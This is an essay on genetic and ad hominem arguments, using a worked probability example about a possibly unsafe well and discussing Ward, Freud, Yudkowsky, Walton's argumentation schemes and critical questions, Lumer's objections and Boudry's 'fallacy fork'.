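Suppose instead that Ann believes the well is unsafe only because her family has a feud with the man who dug it. People with such feuds are as likely to believe this of a safe well as of an unsafe one. If half of them do, 150 owners of unsafe wells and 350 owners of safe ones share Ann's belief, so the chance that her well is unsafe stays at 30%. Any other proportion gives the same answer, as long as it is the same for both kinds of well.

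Finally, suppose that a harmless mineral makes the water taste foul but also kills the germs that make it unsafe. The figures are then reversed. Only 20% of owners with unsafe wells think their wells are unsafe, compared with 80% of owners with safe wells. Ann's belief that her well is unsafe then lowers the chance that it is unsafe to 10%.

A laboratory then tests the water. The test is positive for 90% of unsafe wells and 15% of safe ones, so a positive result is six times as likely if the well is unsafe. Assume that the result doesn't depend on how the water tastes or what the owner thinks. If the result is positive, the chances are as follows.

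| Where Ann's belief came from | Chance that the well is unsafe, given her belief | Chance given her belief and a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasting the water | 63% | 91% |
| A family feud | 30% | 72% |
| The taste of a protective mineral | 10% | 39% |

When a critic reveals the feud to someone who thought Ann had tasted the water, that person's confidence that the well is unsafe should fall from 63% to 30%. The person should now think the well is probably safe because most wells in the region are, but the feud itself is no evidence of safety. After the positive test, the chance that the well is unsafe is 72%, however petty or disgraceful the feud was. If Ann hasn't heard about the test, her belief is still unjustified, even though it is now probably true.

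### Whether causes matter in themselves

In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) starts with an ordinary case in which a cause supports a belief. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and his reason for it. People who say "you just believe that because..." are instead trying to cite a cause that undermines the belief. White doubts that causal facts add anything of their own to such a challenge.

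The calculations about the well give some support to his doubt, because they don't include the feud. They use only how often people hold the belief when it is true and when it is false. If a survey had shown that owners like Ann are no better than chance, you should discount her belief just as much without knowing about any feud. Similarly, someone may doubt their political views after hearing that they hold them only because of where they grew up. The real reason for doubt may be that equally careful people from other places disagree with them, which they probably knew already.

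Still, a belief's causes are often our best evidence about these frequencies. Nobody has surveyed people who have fallen out with well-diggers, but we know enough about feuds to be sure that germs in the water don't affect them.

### The man who thinks someone is watching him

Ward examines a harder case. Andy says that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities, and he believes this mainly because he has paranoid schizophrenia. A critic concludes that Andy's claim is false.

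The argument isn't valid, since people who are worried about Andy might be watching him without the critic knowing. Ward thinks it is usually weak as an inductive argument too. If the people who care about Andy know about his illness, they may even be more likely to be watching him because of it.

The critic could repair the argument by adding the premise that whenever someone makes a claim mainly because of paranoid schizophrenia, the claim is false. This would make the argument valid, but the premise is untrue. Changing "whenever" to "in most cases" gives a premise that might be true, but Ward sees no good reason to assume it. It would require the illness to be a highly anti-reliable source of beliefs, which he finds implausible. His other example is Jason, who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child. Jason's belief is true, so it is a counterexample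 to the claim that such injuries always produce false beliefs.

Ward notes that the argument against Andy would be stronger if he had no close friends, if nobody took much interest in his welfare, and if his illness were recent. These facts would make it less likely that anyone is watching him even if he had never claimed it, so they are direct evidence about the claim, not about its origin. People also rarely monitor all of someone's daily activities, so the critic may be right to think that Andy is probably mistaken, for the same reason that Sober's announcement of exactly 78 people was probably wrong. The illness explains why Andy's word shouldn't change the critic's mind.

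Ward still finds a use for genealogical critiques, his term for attempts to discredit a belief by explaining how it arose. They work best against the premises of an argument. Suppose Jason argues that every animal that lives in the ocean is a fish, that dolphins live in the ocean, and that dolphins are therefore fish. The argument is valid, so a critic can't object to its logic, but can point out that Jason learned the premise about ocean animals from teachers who knew nothing about dolphins. Jason then has to find better support for the premise or argue in some other way. Ward thinks such a challenge is useful even if the premise turns out to be true, because it makes people check.

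Ward's more realistic example is a group of researchers who take money from a drug company and publish results that favour its product. He thinks it is entirely appropriate to mention the money as a reason to look harder at their claims and methods. The money doesn't show that the results are wrong, and there might be a sound argument for the same conclusion. He says people often overstate what such critiques achieve and should use them case by case.

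This is sensible advice, but it doesn't cover what a doctor should believe before anyone has examined the research more closely. That depends on how often researchers with this kind of funding would report good results for a drug that doesn't work, and on whether they would have published bad results.

### Freud on religion

A famous example is Freud's argument in *The Future of an Illusion* against belief in reward and punishment after death. According to Ward, Freud thought people built this belief out of memories of their own helplessness in childhood and that of "the childhood of the human race".

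The epistemic premise is the easiest for Freud to defend. People would want good to be rewarded and evil punished whether or not there was an afterlife, so a belief that came from this wish alone would be like Ann's belief about her well. The causal premise is much harder to defend. Almost everyone was helpless as a child, but not everyone grows up to believe in an afterlife, and many believers can say which parent or book they got the belief from. Freud could answer that the wish explains why the teaching appealed to them, and why somebody first taught it. But then he has to show that nothing else in this long history had any connection with the truth, and nobody has good records of the period when the teaching began. Kahane calls similar historical explanations by Nietzsche "at best sketchy speculations".

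Some believers also have arguments for their religion. Freud's explanation doesn't show that these arguments fail, though it may give believers reason to check whether they would find them as convincing if the conclusion were less comforting. His case is strongest against someone who looks for her reasons for believing and finds little except comfort.

Nietzsche thought that historical refutation was the definitive kind, and that belief in God "falls away" once we know how it originated. It may well fall away in someone who had no other grounds for it, but this wouldn't show that there is no God. Wishful thinking could also explain atheism, since some atheists might prefer that nobody judge them after they die. As Kahane says, there can be debunking explanations of both a belief and its denial. If both succeed, neither side has gained any evidence.

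### Why this belief and not others?

Every belief has causes, so a critic who debunks a belief has to explain what is wrong with its particular causes. Kahane says critics must at least rule out that the same influence, or a similar one, shaped their own view.

He thinks Peter Singer has trouble meeting this condition. Singer is a utilitarian, so he thinks, roughly, that we should do whatever is best for everyone's well-being, counting each person equally. Singer suggests that people may think as they do about abortion, suicide and euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity had dominated for two thousand years. But Nietzsche regarded utilitarianism as a leftover of the same Christian morality.

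Singer also uses evolution against his opponents. He says that it may explain why people favour their relatives and those who help them in return, but not the utilitarian's impartial concern for everyone, which he attributes to a "rational intuition". In reply, Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard isn't special, so if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for those close to us, we can't rescue that concern by extending it to strangers. Utilitarians also need the belief that pain is bad, which is one of the easiest to explain by evolution.

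Kahane concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all in ethics, it will undermine far more moral beliefs than the people who use it want to give up. Singer can still say that he didn't reach impartial concern by extending partial concern. He would then have to explain why this one intuition deserves trust, and his opponents can try to defend their own intuitions in the same way.

Some debunking arguments may undermine themselves. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2015) discusses an argument that we should give up our beliefs about values because people can coherently disagree about them, the truth about them makes no causal difference to the world, and we have no independent grounds for expecting to get them right. The blog points out that all of this seems equally true of the belief that we should give up beliefs for such reasons. This is a serious problem for a principle used to reject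 whole areas of philosophy, but much less of one for a critic who says that a weather forecast came from a coin toss, since anyone can check how well coins predict the weather.

### Explaining a mistake before finding one

The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism," after an imaginary man named Ezekiel Bulver, for the habit of assuming that people are wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells how the young Ezekiel heard his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh, you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel realized that he need never refute anyone again. The journalist James Meigs, quoted in the John Locke Foundation's *That's Not an Argument* (2019), says Lewis had the Freudians and Marxists of his day in mind.

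Anyone can prove that Bulver's father is right about triangles without knowing his sex. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says that critics have to use logic first to find out which arguments fail, and only then, if it interests them, look into the psychological causes of the mistake.

This is a good rule for anyone explaining an error, since there has to be an error to explain. But a debunking argument doesn't have to claim that the belief is false. You can show that Ann has no good reason to think her well is unsafe without testing the water. The critic becomes a Bulverist by then treating the well as safe, or by bringing up the feud when Ann offers the laboratory report as evidence.

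Bulverism is tempting because people can easily think of a discreditable cause for almost any belief. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in his essay *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), advises people to be especially suspicious of such accusations when they already dislike the belief. He also warns against expecting to learn much about a technical question by "sagely psychoanalyzing the personalities involved", and says that technical arguments, if there are any, come first.

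### What to do when a source turns out to be bad

Yudkowsky is more interested in what people should do about their own beliefs. He agrees that a belief's original cause is different from its present justification, which depends on all the evidence now known for and against it. Chemists have so much evidence for the benzene ring that it wouldn't matter if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. But he thinks people change their minds less often than they suppose. Once an idea is in your head, you tend to find support for it everywhere. So he recommends trying hard to doubt everything you got from a basic source if you learn that it was bad, including beliefs that now seem to have other support.

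In the well example, the test result was good evidence because it didn't depend on what Ann believed. If she had kept testing until she got a positive result, and forgotten the negative ones, the positive result would be much weaker evidence. People may find much of the support for their old beliefs in a similar way, by searching until something agrees with them and forgetting what doesn't.

Doubting a belief doesn't mean adopting its opposite. In Yudkowsky's words, "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". A source's claims are evidence for their opposites only if the source is anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than chance, and not merely unreliable. But Yudkowsky also says you should be extremely suspicious if you re-examine the ideas you got from a discredited source and find that they were all correct. If you took 20 yes-or-no beliefs from a source no better than a coin flip, the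 chance that all 20 are true is about one in a million, so if they all pass your review, the review is probably flawed.

His main example is people who stop believing that God wrote the Bible but still think it is full of indispensable ethical wisdom. He says they would do better to treat a claim's appearance in the Bible as a reason to doubt it. This seems fair for beliefs that rested only on the Bible's authority. Someone who has practised forgiveness for years and seen the results has other evidence, though she should ask whether she would have noticed when it went badly.

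Following this advice also requires remembering where your beliefs came from. One reader of the essay commented that a close friend had turned out to be something of a compulsive liar. He no longer trusted what the friend said, but he still remembered some of the friend's old claims as facts and had forgotten who told him. After embarrassing himself by repeating a few of them, he began to mention his sources when he told people things.

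## Walton's tests for attacks on an arguer's character and bias

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career working out when it is fair to answer an argument by attacking the person who gives it. A friend who often lies is a poor source of facts, but he can still give a good argument. If he says that a bridge is closed, his record is a reason to check before taking another route, but it hardly matters if he points to the barrier across the road.

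Walton thought that most traditional fallacies are misuses of argumentation schemes, which are often perfectly good patterns of reasoning, as Hundleby (2024) explains in *The Douglas Walton Reader*. An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of defeasible argument, with its premises and conclusion stated in general form. In one scheme, an expert in some field makes a claim that belongs to the field, and the conclusion is that the claim is true. Courts rely heavily on expert testimony, though textbooks often list appeals to authority as a fallacy. Walton, Reed and Macagno say in *Argumentation Schemes* that it doesn't help to condemn all such evidence as fallacious. We have to judge how strong it is in each case.

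Each scheme therefore comes with critical questions, which an argument of that pattern must survive. For expert opinion, they include whether the claim is in the expert's own field, whether other experts agree, and whether the expert has any evidence. Walton treats ad hominem arguments in the same way. (David Hitchcock, in *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy* (2006), goes further and denies that a move that is sometimes legitimate can be a fallacy at all.)

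Walton also thought that whether an argument is fallacious depends on the kind of conversation it occurs in. He distinguished six main types of dialogue. In a persuasion dialogue, one side tries to convince the other that a claim is true. An inquiry tries to find out whether a claim can be proved, a negotiation aims at a deal, and a deliberation aims at a decision about what to do. In the other two types, people seek information from someone who has it, or just quarrel. A charge of bias can make sense in a persuasion dialogue. Macagno (2013) notes in *Strategies of Character Attack* that it would be ridiculous in a negotiation, because everyone expects the parties to pursue their own interests. For example, a buyer wouldn't accuse a car dealer of bias for wanting a high price.

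Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, give the example of a 1990 panel debate about using force against Iraq. A politician says that force may be needed to uphold international law, and a journalist replies that he showed no such concern when the United Nations was passing resolutions about the Palestinians. Krabbe and Walton say that her reply may be a fallacy under strict rules for resolving a disagreement, but perfectly reasonable in a televised debate, where the goal may be to impress the audience. That seems right about debates. But impressing the audience doesn't make the politician's claim any less likely to be true, so viewers who want to know whether he is right should still apply the stricter rules.

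### Attacks on character

The simplest pattern is the direct ad hominem argument. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, gives it one premise and a conclusion, which amount to this:

1. The speaker is a person of bad character.
2. So we should not accept the speaker's argument.

It has three critical questions:

- How good is the evidence that the speaker has a bad character?
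- Is character relevant in this type of dialogue?
- Is the critic saying that we should reject the speaker's claim absolutely, even if there is other evidence for it, or only that the speaker's support for it should count for less?

Walton points out that lawyers reasonably argue this way whenever they cross-examine a witness about past lies. The jury can't see what the witness saw, so it has to rely on the witness's honesty. The first question matters because many character attacks rest on innuendo, and people who hear a damaging accusation may forget to ask for evidence.

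Sometimes a person's character is the subject of the discussion. Scientific American's *Character Attacks*, a popular account of Walton's views, gives the example of Eliot Spitzer, a governor of New York who had campaigned against corruption and was caught on a wiretap arranging to hire a prostitute. It was fair to bring this up when discussing whether he could govern, but it would have been a poor reply to his arguments about, say, the state budget.

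### Charges of inconsistency

People also attack speakers for not practising what they preach. Walton calls this the circumstantial ad hominem argument:

1. The speaker argues for some conclusion.
2. The speaker's own actions or circumstances show a commitment to the opposite.
3. This casts doubt on whether the speaker sincerely believes the argument.
4. So the argument is less plausible, or not plausible at all.

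The critical questions are:

- Which two commitments conflict, and what is the evidence that the speaker has both?
- Could the speaker explain the conflict, or show that it is no reason for distrust?
- Does the speaker's argument depend on the speaker's credibility?
- Is the critic concluding only that the speaker's credibility is open to question, or that the speaker's conclusion is false?

The first question is often harder to answer than it looks. In an old example, someone accuses a hunter of barbarity for killing innocent animals for fun, and the hunter asks why his critic eats the meat of harmless cattle. But the critic objected to killing for fun, and eating beef doesn't conflict with that. The logician Augustus De Morgan observed in 1847 that the cases would be parallel only if the critic were someone "who turns butcher for amusement".

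Critics can also usefully point out an inconsistency without attacking the speaker's sincerity. Walton treats this as a separate scheme, whose conclusion is only that the speaker's commitments conflict. The speaker then has to give one up or explain how they fit together.

### The parent who smokes

In Walton's standard example, a parent tells her child not to smoke because smoking is unhealthy. The child replies, "You smoke yourself. So much for your argument against smoking!"

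Her advice against smoking really does conflict with her own smoking, but she may be able to explain it. In one version of the example, she says she has tried very hard to give up and can't, because nicotine is addictive. In that case, her smoking isn't a sign that she is insincere, and her experience gives the child another reason not to start.

How the smoker argued determines whether her argument depends on her credibility. If she produced evidence that smoking causes lung disease, that evidence is as good as it would be from a non-smoker. If she only told the child that smoking is dangerous, the child was relying on her word. Krabbe and Walton ask why the child should trust her word if she is inconsistent. The question is fair, but the doubt it raises seems small, because many people do things they sincerely believe are bad for them, and a smoker has no obvious motive to exaggerate the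 dangers of smoking.

The decisive question is what the child concludes. He commits a fallacy if he concludes that her argument is worthless, but he may have a point if he concludes only that her word on the subject should carry less weight. Even if she has no excuse for smoking and has given him no evidence except her word, he can't conclude that smoking is harmless or that nobody has a good argument against it. If he is only asking why he should believe her, he commits no fallacy, even if she has a good answer.

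When Walton turns the direct scheme into a formal one, he keeps only the question about the strength of the conclusion. He sets aside the questions about evidence and relevance because people can ask them about any argument. He says the remaining question is, in effect, whether the attack is an undercutting defeater or a rebutting one. The parent's smoking can undercut her testimony but can't rebut the claim that smoking causes disease.

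### Interest, bias and error

Walton, in *Ad Hominem Arguments*, treats the charge of bias as a type of its own. Krabbe and Walton point out that it is in one way the opposite of a charge of hypocrisy. The hypocrite's opinions don't fit the rest of his life, and the biased speaker's opinions fit his interests all too well. Their description comes to roughly this pattern:

1. The speaker argues for a claim.
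2. The speaker stands to gain if people accept the claim, or was committed to it in advance.
3. So the speaker may not be weighing the evidence on both sides fairly.
4. So the speaker's argument deserves less trust than it would otherwise.

What they and Macagno write about bias suggests four critical questions:

- What is the evidence that the speaker has this interest or commitment?
- Is there reason to think that it has made the speaker ignore or distort evidence on the other side?
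- Does this type of dialogue require the speaker to be impartial?
- Is the critic saying that the speaker's word should count for less, or that there is no point in listening?

In Krabbe and Walton's main example, Bob and Wilma are discussing acid rain. Wilma argues that reports have greatly exaggerated the problem and that doing anything about it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company and says people therefore shouldn't take her argument at face value.

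Bob has shown that Wilma has an interest, meaning she stands to gain if people agree with her. He hasn't shown that she is biased, which would mean she doesn't give contrary evidence a fair hearing. As Macagno says, people who have interests or advocate a position can still consider the other side. People can also be biased with no money at stake, like a politician who just follows the party line.

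And even if Wilma is biased, the reports she complains about might still be exaggerated.

An interest is usually much easier to prove than a bias. Bob can find out in a few minutes who is on the board of a coal company, but to show that Wilma is biased, he would have to compare what she says with the evidence she leaves out. Critics are therefore tempted to prove the interest and assume the bias. But the interest alone is sometimes a good reason for caution, since in some fields funding predicts findings.

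Krabbe and Walton think Bob's remark is a good contribution to the discussion, particularly if Wilma hadn't told anyone about her job. But they raise a problem that they credit to the argumentation theorist Peter Houtlosser. If Wilma had said instead that acid rain is a serious problem, Bob could have called her a hypocrite for working for a company that helps cause it. Someone can attack her whichever side she takes. If such attacks were decisive, the directors of coal companies could never take part in discussions of acid rain.

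Their solution is that the attack gives Wilma something she must be able to answer. She might admit that her view is what people would expect from a coal director, but add that an independent agency recently investigated and reached the same conclusion. Her argument then no longer rests on her own word. The two attacks on her don't seem equally strong. A coal director who says that acid rain is serious is speaking against her own interest, which usually makes a person more believable.

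### Poisoning the well

If Bob says instead that a coal director can never be objective about acid rain, so nobody should believe anything Wilma says about it, he is poisoning the well. Krabbe and Walton use this term for an attack that presents someone as so dogmatic, fanatical or dishonest that nothing they say can ever be reliable. Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, describes it as a tactic for silencing an opponent on an issue that both sides have agreed to discuss. If Wilma mentions the independent investigation, Bob can dismiss it by saying that a coal director would be sure to mention it.

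John Henry Newman, a convert to Catholicism, complained of this treatment when defending himself against the novelist Charles Kingsley, who had questioned his honesty. The Fallacy Files entry on the subject quotes his complaint that "the more triumphant are my statements, the more certain will be my defeat." Readers who had already decided that he was a clever deceiver would see a convincing defence only as further evidence of his cleverness.

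Timing can't be what makes poisoning the well unfair, though some definitions emphasize it. The Fallacy Files entry calls it a pre-emptive ad hominem, and Scientific American describes it as an attack that comes before listeners have formed an opinion, such as mentioning that Tom Cruise is a Scientologist when discussing his latest film. If Wilma's host introduces her as a director of a coal company, the audience hears about her interest before she speaks, but this is ordinary disclosure. The introduction becomes unfair if the host adds that the audience may as well not listen.

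A charge of bias can also be a way to avoid a question. Macagno describes an interview in which a journalist asked the Italian politician Silvio Berlusconi about allegations that he had bribed a witness. The journalist asked whether it wouldn't be better to give up his immunity and stand trial if he was innocent. Berlusconi denied the allegations, called the journalist biased and said he wouldn't waste his time answering. According to Macagno, Berlusconi never proved the charge. Proving it wouldn't have helped him much, because a question doesn't depend on the credibility of the person asking it.

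Krabbe and Walton discuss a related attack in which the critic doesn't accuse the arguer of dishonesty or bias. In their example, a retired Dutch major general tells his family that the government should send ground troops to the Gulf. His grandson answers, "It's all very well for you to talk, grandpa!", because the general won't have to go himself. Margaret Thatcher used a similar argument in 1986 against people who wanted sanctions on South Africa. She said there was nothing moral about people with good jobs and inflation-proof pensions putting black South Africans out of work. The political theorist Steven Lukes objected that this reasoning would prevent most people from taking a moral stand on many issues. Krabbe and Walton reject such attacks in any serious attempt to resolve a disagreement, because the attacks tend to end the discussion.

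This may be too strict when the critic draws a modest conclusion. The Fallacy Files entry uses a 1979 speech about abortion in the Canadian House of Commons as an example of poisoning the well. The speaker said it is really impossible for a man to see the question from a woman's point of view, but concluded that the House needed more women who could speak about it, and didn't say the men's arguments were worthless. People who have been in a situation often know things about it that others don't, so it is reasonable to want to hear from them.

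### Who has to prove what

Critical questions also affect the burden of proof, which is the obligation to support what you say. According to *Diagramming Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (2002), an argument loses its force once someone asks a critical question, and regains it only when the person who gave the argument answers the question successfully.

Under this rule, anyone could defeat any argument by asking enough questions. Thomas Gordon and Walton's computer model of argument, Carneades, avoids this problem by treating some questions differently from others. As Walton describes it, the model has three kinds of premise. Ordinary premises are those the scheme states. Assumptions are unstated premises that hold until someone questions them, and then the person giving the argument has to support them. Exceptions are conditions that would defeat the argument, and the model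 treats them as absent until someone shows that they are present.

The usual example is a bird called Tweety. Birds normally fly and Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that Tweety can fly. Under the model, we withdraw that conclusion if someone shows that Tweety is a penguin, but not if they only ask whether Tweety might be an unusual bird.

In the smoking example, the child is the one making the ad hominem argument, and the model divides the work like this:

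| Question about the child's reply | Kind of premise | Who has to support an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the parent smoke? | Ordinary premise | The child |
| Does smoking conflict with her advice? | Assumption | The child, if she questions it |
| Does her argument depend on her credibility? | Assumption | The child, if she questions it |
| Can she explain the conflict? | Exception | The parent |
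| Is the child rejecting her argument absolutely? | Exception | The parent |

So the child's remark puts the burden on the parent, who can meet it by explaining that she is addicted. She can also ask what her credibility has to do with the medical evidence. The child would then have to show that her argument relied on her word, and if he can't, his attack fails.

Walton tests the model on a dispute from 2005. Rocco DiSpirito, a New York chef, supported a boycott of Canadian seafood to stop the seal hunt, which its opponents called inhumane. The sealers called him a hypocrite because his restaurant served foie gras made from the livers of force-fed geese. A vice-president of the Humane Society defended him, saying the society also opposed foie gras but "this issue is about seals". Walton sides with the sealers. The chef's commitments conflict, nobody has explained the conflict, and his character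 is at issue because the dispute is about ethics. In the model, the sealers' argument is therefore accepted and the chef's is rejected as implausible, unless he can say more in its defence.

This verdict seems wrong by Walton's own test, which is whether the chef's argument depends on his credibility. He argued that the hunt is inhumane, that inhumane treatment of animals should stop, and that a boycott would help stop it. People can look into all of these claims without trusting him, and taking part in a dispute about ethics doesn't make someone a witness. If he had asked people to take his word for what happens on the ice, the sealers would have had a better case. Whatever they thought of his character, they could also have fairly asked him why clubbing seals is worse than force-feeding geese. The model worked correctly, but its result depended on Walton's decision to enter "character is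 at issue" as a well-supported premise.

### Lumer's objections

The philosopher Christoph Lumer thinks the problems start with how Walton arrived at his schemes. Walton and his colleagues collected common patterns of argument, worked out which uses seemed reasonable, and wrote them up in a standard form. Their 2008 collection has 60 main schemes and 44 sub-schemes. Lumer praised this work for its richness and closeness to real arguments in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* (Lumer, 2016), but he concludes in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (Lumer, 2022) that the approach is neither effective nor truly justified.

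Lumer thinks a theory of argument should begin with the purpose of arguments, which in his view is to lead people to justified beliefs. He considers an argument good if its premises make its conclusion true, nearly true or probable. A collection of common argument patterns doesn't show which of them meet this standard. For example, people have used personal attacks to dismiss each other's arguments for centuries, but that isn't evidence that such attacks help anyone find the truth.

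The critical questions don't fill the gap. Lumer observes that they make an argument's success depend on what an opponent does, so a bad argument might succeed because nobody thought to ask the right question. A list of questions also sets no standard for how many need good answers or how good those answers must be. Suppose a jury learns that a witness has lied before. Under Walton's questions, the jurors should give the testimony less weight, but they get no guidance on how much less, and the advice is the same whether the witness lied once or lies every day.

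This vagueness leaves room for prejudice. Peach argues in *Piggybacking In?* that any method of evaluating arguments with schemes has to take account of social bias. For example, jurors who already distrust immigrants may discount an immigrant's testimony almost completely after hearing of one lie, yet believe they have only given it "less weight".

A partial reply is that the questions can be sorted by function, as Verheij (2002) does in *Dialectical Argumentation with Argumentation Schemes*. Some concern whether a premise is true, and others concern whether there are other arguments for or against the conclusion. Both kinds apply to every argument, so the only questions that need to be listed are the rest, which point to exceptions or state conditions for using a particular scheme. Walton and Gordon later added standards of proof to their account to address how good the answers must be.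 No single standard would suit every use of a scheme, because a criminal court should demand more than a family deciding where to eat.

The lack of an epistemic basis is a more serious problem, but ad hominem arguments have a good candidate for one. A record of lying weakens the connection between what a person says and what is true, so it matters only to claims that rest on that person's word. In the example of Ann's well, the family feud made her opinion worthless as evidence but did not weaken the laboratory test. Walton's questions about credibility and the strength of the conclusion help a critic distinguish these two kinds of evidence.

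Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that the schemes can justify themselves. Lumer would probably welcome that, but Walton would have been less happy. He held that defeasible reasoning differs from reasoning with probabilities, because nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. He was right that we rarely have the numbers. There are no statistics on how often parents who smoke give bad advice about smoking, and the child can still usefully ask whether he is relying on his mother's word or on her evidence. But if he is relying on her word, Walton's questions aren't enough for him to decide how far to believe her. He also needs some idea of how often people like her are right.

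## Whether the genetic fallacy is a mistake people make

A child who concludes that smoking is harmless because his mother smokes is making a mistake. Some philosophers think hardly anyone reasons this badly, even though textbooks train students to look for the error.

### Hitchcock's four conditions

In *Why There Is No Argumentum Ad Hominem Fallacy*, David Hitchcock argues that ad hominem arguments are not a fallacy. He adopts Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that is fairly common in real arguments and characteristically deceptive. He takes this to mean that a fallacy must be a piece of reasoning, be mistaken every time, occur fairly often, and deceive the people who commit it. A type of personal attack that fails any of these four conditions is not a fallacy.

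Many insults aren't reasoning. In 1970 Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the House of Commons that a government jet would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic to reach Biafra. A member named Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, said it could make the flight with the proper stops. Trudeau answered that it might not have to stop if Hees came along and "breathed into the tank". He implied that Hees drank, but Hitchcock doesn't think he meant this as evidence about the jet's range. Trudeau was joking to avoid admitting that Hees was right.

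Other attacks do involve reasoning but make a fair point. Hitchcock's example comes from a 2005 talk on climate change by Howard Barker of Canada's weather service. Barker showed a slide saying that almost all criticisms of climate predictions have the backing of people with much to lose if policies change. When someone asked what the audience should conclude, he said that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth." Hitchcock later suggested by email that such remarks usually warn people to scrutinize the critics' arguments. Barker replied, "Exactly!" and added that he had told the audience to look at the quality of an author's citations as well as the author's affiliation.

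This example is weaker than Hitchcock makes it sound. Barker accepted the mild reading only after Hitchcock offered it to him, and his original remarks were harsher, though he didn't say that the criticisms were false. But Hitchcock tells us only what Barker meant, and some of the audience may have concluded that they could ignore the critics.

Hitchcock does discuss one author who judged someone's thinking by a personal defect. In his lectures on rhetoric, Adam Smith said that the philosopher Lord Shaftesbury seemed from his letters to have had a "very puny and weakly constitution", and that people this delicate find abstract reasoning too tiring. Smith meant his listeners to conclude that Shaftesbury's books contained little of it. Hitchcock considers this inference legitimate in principle but probably a bad argument, since Stephen Hawking did very deep abstract work despite severe paralysis.

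In Klement's terms, Smith committed a genetic fallacy if Shaftesbury's health was no evidence about his books. Smith's listeners could also have read one of the books. Hitchcock won't call the argument a fallacy, because other arguments of the same kind are good. For example, someone who hears that an author wrote a history of China in a week can reasonably expect it to contain little research.

So the disagreement is partly about what "fallacy" means. If a fallacy has to be mistaken every time, no broad pattern such as "attacking the person" can be one. But the narrower move of rejecting a claim because of an irrelevant origin is mistaken every time, by definition. Hitchcock agrees that it would be a mistake to treat someone's bias as proof that their position is wrong, but he doesn't think people do this. His evidence is a handful of examples, all of which he reads charitably.

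### The fallacy fork

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, extend this doubt to the whole traditional list of fallacies. They pose a dilemma they call the fallacy fork. If you define a fallacy strictly, as an argument meant to prove its conclusion or make it very likely, examples are easy to refute, but hardly anyone gives such arguments. If you define it loosely enough to fit what people really say, examples are common, but many of them are reasonable, and the definition doesn't distinguish these from the bad ones.

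In Ward's example of Andy, who has paranoid schizophrenia, few people would commit the strict version of the fallacy by saying "Andy is ill, so nobody is watching him". They are more likely to say that his illness is a reason not to take his word for it, which is reasonable.

Boudry and colleagues give the Ouija board as one example. People at a séance rest their hands on a glass, which moves around a circle of letters and spells out messages, though nobody feels that they are pushing it. Psychologists explain this by the ideomotor effect, small muscle movements that people make without noticing. This explanation removes the reason for thinking that a spirit was present, though it doesn't prove that none was.

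How strongly an explanation of this kind counts against a belief depends on details that no definition of the genetic fallacy captures. Researchers can induce out-of-body experiences in the laboratory, and the known triggers include lack of oxygen and certain drugs, which people also encounter outside it. Boudry and colleagues point out that the case against a paranormal explanation would be weaker if only some exotic kind of brain stimulation could induce these experiences.

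Boudry and colleagues also defend suspicion of a researcher's sympathies. When the psychologist Daryl Bem published apparent evidence of psychic powers, many sceptics distrusted it before reading it closely because they knew he was sympathetic to the paranormal. Other researchers then failed to replicate his results and found serious flaws in his methods. Boudry and colleagues say that this vindicated the suspicion. It did vindicate the suspicion as a reason to check the results, but the failed replications and the flaws in his methods discredited them.

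Boudry came to his view partly through teaching. In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, he recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. They started seeing fallacies everywhere and labelled arguments instead of engaging with them, but most of what they found turned out not to be fallacious on closer inspection. When Boudry tried the exercise himself, he usually found none. Textbooks are also a poor guide to how common fallacies are. Hundleby (2010), in *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation*, analysed thirty textbooks and found that their examples were often only a few sentences long, taken out of context, or invented by the textbook author.

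### From "be careful" to "ignore it"

Many readers didn't believe that clear fallacies are rare. Boudry reports that the sceptic Steven Novella told him he needed to "get out more". A reader of the Persuasion essay replied more usefully that even if people don't make these mistakes in the formal logical sense, they make them all the time by overstating how strong their evidence is.

This seems right, and it is a problem for the fork. Hardly anyone says that a drug trial must be wrong because the manufacturer paid for it. But people can reasonably argue that the funding is a reason for caution, and then misapply that argument by ignoring the trial altogether.

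Walton made a similar suggestion, describing fallacies as arguments that people press too aggressively. Boudry and colleagues reply that too much of anything is bad by definition, so this doesn't help anyone tell good arguments from bad ones. But we can sometimes say how much is too much. Someone who heard about the feud behind Ann's belief about her well should have gone back to 30%, the figure for wells in general, and going down to 5% would have been a definite mistake. Boudry and colleagues could accept this, since they approve of using probability to judge arguments, but they object that the word "fallacy" adds nothing to the calculation.

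Boudry also gives a real example that is hard to excuse. In his essay for the Blog of the APA, he says that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and that the tobacco industry brought this up when Western countries were considering their own bans. He agrees that this was a bad argument, because the overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the Nazis. It is hard to defend the industry as only suggesting a second look at the policy, because someone who sincerely wanted one would have talked about the medical evidence.

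### Hints and evasions

Speakers often leave the damaging conclusion for the audience to draw. Boudry and colleagues imagine a debater who mentions that an opponent is on a drug company's payroll. If anyone objects, the debater can reply that this was just a fact, not an argument. Boudry and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that "it is not in the nature of bad reasoning to express itself thus unambiguously".

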